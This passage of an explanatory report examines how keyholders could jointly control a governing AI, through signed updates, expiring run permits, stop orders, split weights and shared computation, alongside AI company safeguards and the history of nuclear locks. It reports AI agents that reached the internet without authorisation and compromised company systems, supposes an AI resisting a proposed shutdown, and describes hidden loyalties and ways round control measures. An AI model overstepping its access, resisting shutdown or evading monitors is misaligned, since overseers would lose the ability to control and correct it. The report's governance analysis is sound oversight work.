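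3. Independent testers try out the new version on other protected machines. The brokers are the enforcement point again, and they release the key only to an approved testing program.
4. The keyholders study the results, and six of the nine sign the hash. They are the enforcement point themselves, because no machine can make this judgement for them.
5. Each server receives the file. Its guarantee processor counts the signatures and checks that the version number is higher than the last one. Without this second check, somebody could reinstall a faulty old version, which still has its genuine signatures.
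6. The server proves what it is running and receives the key. The program that loads the model is the last enforcement point, and it compares the file's hash with the one the keyholders signed.

An operator who preferred the old version could still decline to install the new one. Petrie and Aarne deal with this by making chips depend on an expiring licence that states the oldest version it covers. A server that skipped the pension repair would stop working when its current licence expired.

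Some changes need fewer than six signatures. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting a setting within a fixed range, such as a yearly rise in pensions. A change to the standing instructions affects every case, so it should need as many signatures as retraining, though the keyholders can at least read it before they sign.

Updates can also change who approves later updates and how many approvers are needed. In the simplest version of the design, this amendment power has the same threshold as everything else. A group that wanted a higher threshold for amendments would have to write it into the checking program from the start.

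### Permits that expire and orders to stop

Keyholders can stop an AI in two ways. They can send a signed stop order, and the AI keeps running until they do. Or the AI can depend on a run permit that they must keep renewing, so it stops if they do nothing.

Run permits come from work on controlling AI chips, where they are usually called offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed disabling chips that lack an unused licence from a regulator. It estimated that an update to built-in software could add a basic version to existing chips within a year, if they had certain common security features. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), a licence is a temporary password for a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets a new one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute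 Governance* (2025) calls such licences a pause button and names forgery as a main risk. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of separate locks into each chip, and mentions that a chip could require the cryptographic consent of several parties before it runs.

The AI stops if its permit is not renewed, so under a 6-of-9 rule any four keyholders can stop it by refusing to sign. If one signature is enough to renew the permit, all nine must refuse. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a one-signature rule for chips in several countries. A licence from any one of a group of major states would keep a chip running, so no state could disable another's chips unless the whole group agreed.

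Permits and stop orders also fail in opposite ways. If a plotter cuts the servers' connection to the outside world, a stop order can't get through and the AI keeps running, perhaps on the plotter's behalf. With a permit, the same sabotage shuts the AI down once the permit expires. But the accidental loss of four shares would also shut it down, and pensions would go unpaid.

Stop orders are much faster than waiting for a permit to expire. If the keyholders renewed a three-month permit yesterday and discover a secret loyalty today, the permit still has almost three months to run. A weekly permit would cut the wait to seven days at most, but it would require 52 signings a year, and people who sign something every week may stop checking what it is. Petrie and Aarne see the same trade-off between quick enforcement and the burden on operators. They also point out that a chip needs a reliable way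 to measure time. If it counts its own computing steps instead, an operator can leave it idle and save up permitted use for later.

The two methods work well together. A stop order that takes three signatures could deal with emergencies, while a permit that takes six could stop the AI if somebody blocked the order or prevented the keyholders from meeting. Permits may also make it easier to object. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes a committee member who suspects that an AI is dangerous but hesitates to propose shutting it down. If the others vote no and the AI learns of the proposal, it may take steps to make a later shutdown harder. With a permit, the member can decline to sign without proposing anything.

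### When the power to stop is itself a threat

Critch and Krueger suggest that the threshold for shutdown could vary by system. Some systems might require every overseer to agree, while for others it might make sense to let any single overseer stop the system alone. They see shared control partly as a way to avoid races between rivals. If two rival institutes each worry about how the other will use its new AI, they could give each other some control over their systems. The simplest mechanism the paper mentions is a program that runs only after several users have entered their passwords.

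Critch and Krueger raise two problems. The parties might stop the system so often that it becomes useless and nobody wants to share it. More seriously, the ability to threaten the shutdown of an AI that society depends on "is a privilege that could easily be abused". They would therefore give this power only to highly secure and trustworthy institutions, and allow it to be taken away from anyone suspected of abuse. They also see this danger as a general reason not to build AI systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

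A governing AI that pays pensions and directs the police is that kind of system. A committee could write rules for expelling a keyholder who threatened a shutdown, but expulsion is an amendment, and if amendments need eight of nine votes, two keyholders working together can block it. A better protection would be to make the threat less frightening, for example by keeping enough trained staff and older software to pay everyone the same pension as last month while the AI is off.

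The same idea can be built into the chips. *International Security Applications* suggests that chips could always allow some baseline of computation, such as running models that the authorities have already confirmed safe. Nobody could revoke this permission. Petrie and Aarne warn that the level would be hard to set, because a generous baseline leaves the keyholders with little control and a very small one is hardly better than none. If somebody later found a security flaw in the baseline, the keyholders couldn't repair it without the users' cooperation.

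### Splitting the model itself

With protected processors, keyholders approve a program once, and it then answers any number of questions. Some researchers have looked for ways to require every keyholder to take part in each run of the model.

*Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to divide the weights themselves between parties. A neural network processes data in layers, each of which passes its results to the next. If Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds the rest, they answer a question by having Alice run her layer and send the results to Bob, who finishes the calculation. To train the model, Bob also works out the error and sends corrections back to Alice. Neither can use or train the model alone, and the method adds little computation.

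But Bob has almost the whole model, and he could try to retrain the missing layer. The researchers, most of them at DeepMind, measured how much work this would take. They trained a network, erased one of its layers or blocks, and trained it again until it recovered. They then divided the work of retraining by the work of reaching the same performance the first time, using the fastest method they had. A score of 0 would mean that replacing the missing part took no work, and a score of 1 that it took as much work as training from scratch.

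The researchers tested two image classifiers and three kinds of game-playing agent. Fully recovering either classifier took about 40% as much training as the original, though partial recovery often took much less. The number of erased weights made little difference, but their type and position mattered more. Game-playing agents were harder to repair, because an agent with a missing layer plays badly and can't collect useful experience. Recovery became much easier when one type of agent kept its memory of earlier games. Records of a governing AI's past decisions might help a thief in a similar way.

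Martic and colleagues thought that 40% might be prohibitive for a model trained over months or years, but they advised treating the figure with caution because they had tried only a few retraining methods. The figure is an upper limit on the difficulty for those networks, and a faster method would lower it. Even at 40%, a large company or a state could probably afford to cheat.

Splitting the model also requires unanimity, because the model can't run with a part missing. The parties could set a threshold instead by giving out several copies of each part, but a 6-of-9 rule would need 126 different parts, the same as the number of padlocks in Shamir's scheme for that rule. Five parties who conspired would lack only one part, which is close to the situation Martic and colleagues tested.

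A newer version guards against people who collect the parts one at a time. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider a model trained and run by many volunteers. An attacker could leave, rejoin under a new name and receive a different part. To stop the attacker from combining these parts, neighbouring parts keep changing in ways that cancel out. Suppose one part outputs 6 and the next multiplies it by 5, giving 30. If the first part then doubles its output to 12 and the second halves its multiplier to 2.5, the answer is still 30. But somebody who combines the old first part with the new second part gets 6 × 2.5 = 15 instead of 30.

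The real system uses random matrices instead of the number 2. On two small models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion weights, 10,000 such changes left performance intact, and making one change every 30 seconds slowed answers by about 3%. Repairing a model stitched together from mismatched parts took at least 60% as much training data as training one from scratch. The scheme resembles refreshing key shares and has the same weakness, which is that the parts fit together if all their holders conspire at the same moment.

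### Computing on shares

Secure multi-party computation gives a much stronger guarantee. Each weight is split into random-looking shares, as with a key, and the parties calculate with the shares without reassembling the weight. Suppose a weight of 7 is split into 3 for one server and 4 for another, and the model has to multiply it by 5. The servers compute 15 and 20, which add to 35, and neither server learns that the weight is 7.

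Multiplication is harder when the other number is also secret. If the 5 is split into 2 and 3, the product is (3 + 4) × (2 + 3). Expanding it gives some terms that combine a share from one server with a share from the other, and the servers have to exchange disguised messages to compute them. Other steps, such as checking whether a hidden number is above zero, need more messages still, and a large model performs billions of operations for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

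*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems that run language models with this or related methods. The largest model anyone had run under full cryptographic protection had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024, while ordinary models have passed a trillion. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that the first system to handle a 7-billion-weight model needed about five minutes per token.

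Das and colleagues also projected the processing time for larger models. With 70 billion weights, one token would take from about two minutes to about four hours, depending on the method. Without protection, it takes a few hundredths of a second. With 405 billion weights, the range is from about six minutes to almost a day. Even at the two-minute rate, a 300-token letter about a pension would take nearly ten hours. That time excludes preparation, which for the fastest method means producing about 1.4 terabytes of key material and sending it to the servers.

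Das and colleagues estimate that private computation is still 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary computation for a 70-billion-weight model. In *FuseFSS*, Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) made one of the fastest private methods 1.24 to 1.5 times faster, and processed a 128-token text with GPT-2 in 1.07 seconds.

The security assumptions don't fit a governing AI very well either. Most of the systems assume that every party follows the protocol and at worst tries to learn secrets from the messages it receives. Ma and colleagues assume that their two servers don't collude and rely on a dealer to hand out the key material. Their basic setting protects the user's question and treats the weights as public, but keyholders would need to hide the weights.

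Homomorphic encryption is a related method in which one computer calculates with encrypted numbers and produces an encrypted answer. Keyholders could split the decryption key and so control the decryption of each answer separately. This method is also slow, and the four-hour figure above comes from it.

For now, multi-party computation is practical for signing an update but not for running a large model. Of the three methods, only protected processors can already run a commercial model at a useful speed with secrets from more than one party. A governing AI built today would probably have to use them, even though they rely on hardware.

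### What no key can do

Cheng points out that once a host has access to a model, that access can't be revoked, so new keys can't recall weights that somebody has already copied unencrypted. Chips that require a permit to run a model would help a little, because a thief needs chips as well as weights, but only if enough of the world's chips had this requirement.

Encryption doesn't fully prevent copying. Cheng argues that if attackers hold a locked model and can get unlimited authorised answers from it, those answers contain enough information to reconstruct what the model does. Limiting the number of questions makes this harder, but a governing AI has to answer a great many.

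Signatures prove only that six keyholders approved this exact file, not that the update is harmless. If the training team had hidden a loyalty in the pension repair, the update would still pass every check in the six steps, and the signatures would make the tampered version official. The keyholders depend on the testers, who may well miss a hidden loyalty.

A program can't easily make this judgement for the keyholders either. *International Security Applications* points out that a chip enforcing rules on its own would need to work out from technical information whether a computation is dangerous. This may not be entirely possible, because the harm often depends on what people do with the result. The same analysis of bank records could find tax evaders or an opposition party's donors.

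Keys also can't make a model obey. Standing instructions with nine valid signatures may tell the AI to treat all bidders equally, but the signatures only control which text the model receives. Whether the model follows that text depends on its training. A lock outside the model can limit the damage, for example by blocking payments above a certain size unless humans sign for them, but it can't make the model's smaller decisions fair.

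Finally, none of these locks covers the information the AI works from. An official who falsifies income records can redirect pensions without having any of the six powers, because the AI will process the false records in the way its keyholders approved.

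## How do AI companies guard these powers today?

The companies that build today's strongest AI models already hold all six powers over them. Some of their published rules require a second person's approval before anyone uses one of these powers, but none of the rules described below gives that role to an outsider.

### Two people for the weights

In May 2025 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, activated a stricter set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to Anthropic, these include more than 100 security controls, one of which is a two-person rule it calls "two-party authorization for model weight access".

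Other controls make theft harder if that rule fails. Anthropic's ASL-3 report also lists limits on how much data can leave the network at a time. Weights are enormous files, so a thief who had to send them out slowly would be easier to catch. Staff computers run only approved programs, and engineers must follow set procedures when they change a system.

The strength of a two-person rule depends on who can give the second approval. If fifty engineers are eligible and any two are enough, a thief can ask whichever colleague is least likely to object. The thief has far fewer people to try if approval has to come from a separate security team. Anthropic says that its controls mainly target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. A chief executive who orders two employees to copy the weights poses a different problem, closer to the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe.

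Some security guidance is less strict. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research institute RAND, recommends limiting access to weights by role and privilege. RAND's full list of controls has 19 entries for the weights of a deployed model, including encryption, backups, guards and digital signatures. None requires approval from two people, so any engineer with the right role could act alone to copy the weights.

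In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI also described role-based limits on its research computers. It said that it was reducing standing privileges, which are permissions that a person or program has all the time instead of requesting them when needed.

### Running a model without its safeguards

A security researcher can't study an attack with a model that refuses to discuss it, so companies make exceptions. Anthropic gives some users access to models without the filters that restrict dangerous output. It first checks whether their organisation is legitimate, whether they comply with its policies and how well they protect information.

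Employees are a harder case because they can use a model before the public knows it exists. An earlier version of Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models need, covered use by employees as well as customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Employees who then use it for ordinary work get the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons as the public. OpenAI also monitors all of this use because the model can now reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code.

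At the research stage, staff work with models that haven't finished their safety training. OpenAI contains these models by cutting the training computers off from the internet and monitoring everything its most capable models produce. These measures restrain the model more than the person using it. The monitors that OpenAI described in August look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. A researcher who asked for a plan to ruin the opposition's donors might not trigger any of these monitors. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), from the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, argues that safeguards must cover risky internal uses as well as public releases.

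### The edits to Grok's instructions

In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found a line in its standing instructions to ignore all sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. Users could find the line because xAI had left the instructions open to view, and the company removed it after they complained.

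Three months later, in the early hours of 14 May, somebody edited the instructions again, and Grok began producing answers about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" in a statement that Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) dates to 15 May and the German site The Decoder to 16 May, probably because of the time difference. xAI said someone had circumvented its existing code review process for such changes. According to VentureBeat, it promised a 24-hour monitoring team and further checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It also began publishing the instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could comment on every change, Newsday reported.

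The May case is more worrying because xAI already had a review process. If somebody could bypass it, Grok's servers must have accepted instructions that nobody had properly reviewed. Servers that loaded only text with two valid signatures would have rejected both edits, unless the editor could also change the servers or had both keys. Publishing the instructions helps outsiders spot a bad line, but it doesn't prove that the servers are using the published text. To prove that, xAI would need something like the attestation described earlier.

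Staff review also does not restrain the company itself. In July 2025 xAI changed Grok's instructions again, and users accused the chatbot of a conservative bias. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that such an edit can alter a model's behaviour quickly, without a full update. A company is entitled to change its own chatbot, but if a governing AI were run the same way, its owner could authorise an instruction that favoured certain bidders.

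### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that tracks research jobs and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains how it works:

1. Monitoring models read a job's reasoning and actions. If they find a problem, they can raise an alarm or stop the job, depending on how serious it is.
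2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its ID to Control Room.
3. The next time the job asks for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If it doesn't, the software refuses.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions. In effect, each job has a run permit that expires within seconds, so a saboteur can't keep it running by blocking a stop order. If Control Room fails, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. 日本時事新聞 adds that the halt works even if researchers haven't built a stop function into their own programs.

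But the 35 seconds start only when a person or program gives the order. On 20 September 2026, before OpenAI announced the system, an AI agent in training found a way to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes, and a person started investigating three minutes later. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that the agent still ran for two and a half hours.

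Several parties can each stop a job on their own, including the monitoring software, which can do so without human approval. Under OpenAI's August rules, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing when in doubt is a sensible default for a power to stop jobs. The rules don't specify who has the final say or how many people must agree. OpenAI also described reviewing paused jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume, but didn't say whose approval this took.

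OpenAI gains speed by centralising the decision. All its frontier research jobs depend on one system, so whoever controls that system could halt them all, by mistake or as a threat. In a company, this would waste research time. If a governing AI depended on a similar system, one administrator could stop a country's pension payments in 35 seconds. An administrator might also be able to mark a stopped job as permitted. The automatic refusal wouldn't prevent this, because nothing would have failed. A government that copied the design could keep jobs easy to stop but require several signatures to restart one or to change what the monitors check for.

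### Who can say no?

Being able to stop an AI is of little use if nobody is in a position to order it. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call the first of these technical control. Institutional control also requires identifiable people with the information, authority, independence and time to use it. They put three questions to AI companies and to anyone who funds, regulates or uses their systems:

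1. Who inside the organisation can say no, and who is answerable for a yes?
2. Who outside it checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
3. What happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

An adequate answer has to include a named person, a date, and a number that someone else can measure. It also needs either a stop that the organisation has used, or has tested in front of independent observers, or an admission that it has done neither.

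OpenAI can partly answer the first question, since it has stopped its own work. It paused some training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, and it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. 日本時事新聞 reports that an internal safety advisory group can review decisions at each stage, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Both are groups, whereas Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person responsible for each decision so that responsibility isn't lost in a committee.

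The third question is partly about noticing problems in time. OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from AI agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Between those months, agents compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, another AI company. Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to publish how long each new generation of AI took to build and how long an independent team needed to check it. They don't treat any particular ratio of the two times as safe, but a widening gap would be a warning that unresolved problems were being carried into the next generation.

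Outsiders can investigate and publish, as the research organisations METR and Redwood Research did after the July incident. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same commitment. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but compare it unfavourably with bank supervision. A bank can't cut off its supervisor's pay, and the supervisor can move from questions to warnings to orders to freezing a product. The planned evaluators would have none of these protections or powers. As of October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues could find no leading AI company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

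Companies have publicly promised to stop development if risks get too high, but they decide when those promises apply. Under its voluntary safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt further development if a model reaches a "Critical" level of risk, until it has specified adequate safeguards, Fortune (2026) reported. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached that level in hacking. It held back its largest planned training run and paused many other jobs, but continued some Astra training and testing under stricter security. OpenAI itself judged that this was consistent with the policy, which may have been reasonable given how preliminary the evidence was. When it announced these decisions, it also said it would revise the framework.

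Most of the evidence on all these measures comes from the companies themselves, and some of the measures are still only plans.

| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| Two-party authorization for weights | In force, according to Anthropic |
| Pauses in training | Used by OpenAI in 2026 |
| Halt within 35 seconds | In operation for frontier research jobs, according to OpenAI |
| No unreviewed edits to Grok's instructions | Promised by xAI in May 2025 |
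| Outside evaluators with employee-level access | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 |
| Full safety cases (structured, evidence-based arguments about risk) for frontier training | A long-term aim, in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* |
| An outsider with the power to order a stop | None described by a leading company as of October 2026 |

On this evidence, no outside party holds a key that an AI company couldn't bypass. The European Union's AI Act requires leading companies to adopt a policy like the Preparedness Framework, but such a policy doesn't give anyone else a key. In the United States, lawmakers were still working to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. A government can order a company to stop, but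 the company's staff would have to carry out the order. The firms that own the computers may have the closest thing to an outside off-switch. OpenAI, for example, has described research systems that run on Microsoft's Azure cloud. A cloud provider could presumably cut off a customer, but it would be a business partner with its own interests, and the customer could take a copy of the weights to another provider.

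## What have nuclear locks and the two-person rule shown?

Around 1960 the United States also lacked reliable control over the nuclear weapons it kept at its allies' bases in Europe. Under US law only the president could authorise their use, but very little prevented an ally from using one anyway. American inspectors found aircraft in Germany and Turkey standing ready on the runway with live nuclear weapons and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only visible American control was a lone sentry with a carbine. At the German base, the 18-year-old sentry told the inspectors he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly tried to take off, and Harold Agnew, a weapons physicist in the group, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

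Weapons engineers came up with a better answer, the permissive action link, a lock built into a nuclear weapon that prevents its use without the right code. President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962 in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (NSAM 160, 1962). He chose the widest option, which cost $23.4 million and covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO forces in Europe, including those in American hands. Locking only the allies' most worrying weapons would have cost $2.9 million.

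Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a list of four things a lock might achieve, in order of difficulty:

1. Stop one deranged person from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Prevent unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat.
4. Make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seizes it.

Wiesner thought that the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter soldiers from unauthorised use. Seizure was harder to protect against, because a captor has time to work on the lock, so the weapon would have to destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass it. The same threats apply to AI. A two-person rule for copying weights mainly protects against an individual acting alone, while a government that sends troops into a data centre is attempting seizure.

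Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the code. If necessary, the American officer guarding the weapon could have it, which would leave the weapon as ready to use as it had been without a lock. This flexibility made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that how much a lock hindered use of the weapon depended on who held the code.

### How the lock works

Most of the details about nuclear locks are still secret. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin pieced together what he could from public documents.

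The earliest locks were mechanical and had three digits. On some weapons the lock covered a socket, and arming the weapon required inserting a plug into it. A later version had four digits so that two people could each know half of the code. This is a crude way to split a secret, because someone who knows two digits has only 100 combinations left to try, whereas one share from a 2-of-2 split by Shamir's method would leave all 10,000 equally likely.

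Newer locks take codes of six or twelve digits, and the weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong ones. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, so a thief allowed ten guesses would have one chance in 100,000 of finding it. The same lock can accept different codes for different actions, such as unlocking a whole group of weapons, running a test or changing the code.

Thieves could also wire around the lock without entering the code, which was fairly easy with the first models. To make this very hard, engineers buried later locks deep inside the weapon and surrounded them with a skin that ruins the weapon if anybody pierces it.

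Bellovin suspects that the locks interrupt the high-voltage supply to the detonators. He advises computer engineers to find the one step that every use must go through and to put the lock there. xAI's review process for Grok's instructions was not such a step, because somebody could change the live instructions without it. For an AI's weights, the best candidate is the release of the decryption key to a chip.

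### Twelve years late

Wiesner expected the last lock to be in place by August 1964. Ten years later, an armed conflict broke out between two NATO members, apparently Greece and Turkey. The US defence secretary learned that many of the American nuclear weapons there had no coded locks, and that some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons. The military did not finish installing the locks until about 1976. In 1981, about half of the weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

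Much of the delay came from the armed forces. A nuclear weapon should always work when the president orders it and never work otherwise, but any device that prevents unordered use can also break and block an ordered one. Wellerstein (2019), in *NC3 Decision Making*, describes every existing command system as a compromise between the two aims. The generals cared most that the weapons would work when ordered. They also resented the idea that anyone needed protection from them. According to Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, many of them considered Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order to install the locks as an insult, although its original purpose was to guard against allies and enemy raids.

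The generals eventually accepted the locks because they could station locked weapons close to the front line with less fear that Soviet troops would capture and use them. AI companies might also accept controls that benefit them. A threshold that let a company sell one system to several governments that distrust one another would probably be easier to introduce than one that only restrained its chief executive.

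### Eight zeros

NSAM 160 did not apply to the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) postponed a decision about those missiles until a feasibility study was ready. They later got a lock with an eight-digit code. Bruce Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, said that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set every code to 00000000.

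If Blair was right, the officials who had wanted the locks didn't know they were useless. In an article that a blog reposted as *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013), he recalled that when he told Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, about the zeros years later, McNamara demanded to know who had authorised them.

The Pentagon rejects the story. It told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014). Blair (2015) replied with three pieces of evidence from the Air Force's own papers:

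- A 1973 manual told crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions".
- The launch checklist told them to turn a switch that enabled the missiles. It had no step for entering a different code first.
- Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977 describes removing the code from the launch centres and installing panels that needed a code from higher command.

The manual by itself is weak evidence, because the zeros could have been just a resting position. The other two documents are much harder to reconcile with the denial. The exact digits also matter less than where the code was, because if it was already in the launch centre, as the official history indicates, the lock could not have stopped the crew.

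An inspector who only counted locks would have found nothing wrong. A drill with the wrong code would have been more useful, because it would have shown whether the missile's lock rejected it. The keyholders of a governing AI could run a similar test by regularly sending the servers a harmless update with five signatures when the rules require six. If a server installs the update, it is not enforcing the threshold.

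### Two keys, a spoon and a string

Before 1977 the main safeguard against a rogue crew was the two-person rule. A launch centre had two keys several metres apart, and the officers had to turn them within a few seconds of each other. This was meant to stop one person from turning both, but Bellovin has read that launch officers kept discovering that one person could do it by fastening a spoon to one key, tying a string to the spoon and pulling the string while turning the other key.

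The rule also required two qualified people to watch each other whenever they were near the weapons or their controls. Blair wrote that crew members regularly slept on duty and that the Air Force turned a blind eye. In his account, this is how the missiles finally got real codes. Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews, which meant more shifts for each of them, so it decided to let one officer nap while the other stayed awake. It then needed a technical replacement for the second pair of eyes. (Bellovin gives the credit to Blair, for reporting the zeros to Congress.)

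Since the change, two officers can't launch a missile on their own initiative, because the unlock code arrives with the order. Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons* that five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 missiles. When an order arrives, each crew checks that it is authentic, enters the code and turns its keys. This counts as one vote, and two votes launch the missiles.

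This is a 2-of-5 threshold, so blocking a launch takes four crews. If three crews, or six officers, refused, the other two crews could still launch the missiles. Four officers could prevent a launch, but only if each belonged to a different crew. The Air Force presumably chose a low threshold so that an enemy could not prevent a launch by destroying a few bunkers, but the low threshold also means that individual refusals have very little effect.

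The crews have little basis for refusing an order. They can confirm that it is genuine, but from an underground bunker they can't tell why the president gave it or whether it is lawful. Keyholders who receive the hash of a new AI model are in the same position unless somebody they trust has tested the model.

### Why the rule stops below the president

The US president can order a nuclear strike without a second person's agreement. A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase that contains a list of prepared strikes and equipment for contacting the command centre. The president chooses a strike and reads out a code from a plastic card. This code, often called "the nuclear code", only proves the president's identity. Officers at the command centre then send out the launch order, a message of about 150 characters that includes the codes to unlock the weapons. Land-based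 missiles can leave their silos two minutes after the crews receive the order.

Advisers may object, but according to the Congressional Research Service, neither the military nor Congress can overrule the president's order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but only the few senior officers who deal with the president directly would know enough to judge whether it is legal. The Service expects their doubts to lead to discussion and a modified order more often than to a refusal.

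Some officials have tried to improvise a check on the president. In 1974 James Schlesinger, the defence secretary, was worried about President Nixon's behaviour and told the military to consult him or the secretary of state about any nuclear order. In the last days of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, the country's top military officer, asked to be called about any such order. Knight-Boyle notes that nobody in the chain of command would have had to obey either man.

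Dumbacher writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War* that President Truman claimed sole authority over nuclear weapons at the end of the Second World War to limit what his generals could do. He and his successors had reason to. One general who served under Thomas Power, a head of Strategic Air Command, later said he used to worry that Power was unstable and was able to launch the force. Locks and codes gradually took that ability away from everyone except the president, which solved the problem of the rogue general but left a single point of control.

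Supporters of sole authority argue mainly that it allows a faster decision and makes retaliation more certain. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. After the time needed to detect the attack and send out orders, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide. An enemy who knew that two people had to agree might also hope to kill one of them, or expect them to argue until it was too late. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* also identifies a benefit in leaving the decision to a civilian rather than the military, though requiring two civilians to agree would preserve that benefit.

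Both arguments are strongest when missiles are already on their way. If the president wants to strike first, there may be hours or days to ask somebody else. Most reform proposals therefore leave the president's authority to retaliate unchanged.

### Who would give the second signature?

The question became urgent again in 2026, during the war in Iran. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, warned that the president showed psychological traits that might lead to an unwise nuclear strike. The main proposals are older and differ over who else should have to agree to a strike.

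A bill first introduced in 2016 would require Congress to approve any first strike. Singh (2018), in *Unchecked and Unbalanced*, considers this the worst place to put the check. The House might vote yes and the Senate no, and an enemy watching the debate would have a strong reason to attack before it ended. He prefers a plan by the security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman. Under that plan, the defence secretary would confirm that an order came from the president, and the attorney general would confirm that it was legal.

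The weakness here is that the president appoints both officials and can fire them. Singh accepts that a president might fill the posts with loyalists or dismiss anyone who refused, as Nixon did in 1973, when he went through two Justice Department leaders before a third agreed to fire the Watergate prosecutor. Singh thinks the scandal would still deter most presidents, and that even a purge of officials would be better than a nuclear strike.

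The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Three Heads Are Better Than One* (2020) proposes officials in the line of succession as keyholders instead, because the government already tracks where they are and can reach them at any moment. The first two are normally the vice-president and the Speaker of the House. Both are elected and the president can't dismiss them, which makes them much better choices than cabinet members. If they could not be reached in time, the president could act alone.

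Knight-Boyle doubts that any version would work. Giving officials a veto may be unconstitutional, and if one of them were dead, missing or unconvinced, the country might be unable to respond to an attack. She concludes that sole authority may be the least bad system as long as nuclear weapons exist. A rule that lapses when an official can't be reached addresses part of her objection, but it gives a president who wants to act alone a reason to make officials unreachable. Requiring the president and either one of two officials would be safer, since the loss of one official would not block a launch.

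As far as outsiders can tell, other countries have tried sharing the launch decision. Wellerstein reports that Russia's president, defence minister and chief of staff each carry a communications case, and that at least two of them must approve a launch. In China, the heads of two committees must agree, but the same man headed both when Wellerstein wrote. Israel may have a better rule, under which the prime minister and defence minister must both consent, and another minister takes over the second role if one person holds both jobs.

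| Arrangement | Needed to act | Needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| US president ordering a strike | 1 person | 1 person |
| Crews of a Minuteman squadron | 2 of 5 crews | 4 crews |
| Officers on a US missile submarine (reported) | 4 officers | 1 officer |
| Russia (reported) | 2 of 3 officials | 2 officials |
| China on paper | 2 committee heads | 1 committee head |
| China with one man in both posts | 1 person | 1 person |
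| US president and the next two in line | 3 people | 1 person |

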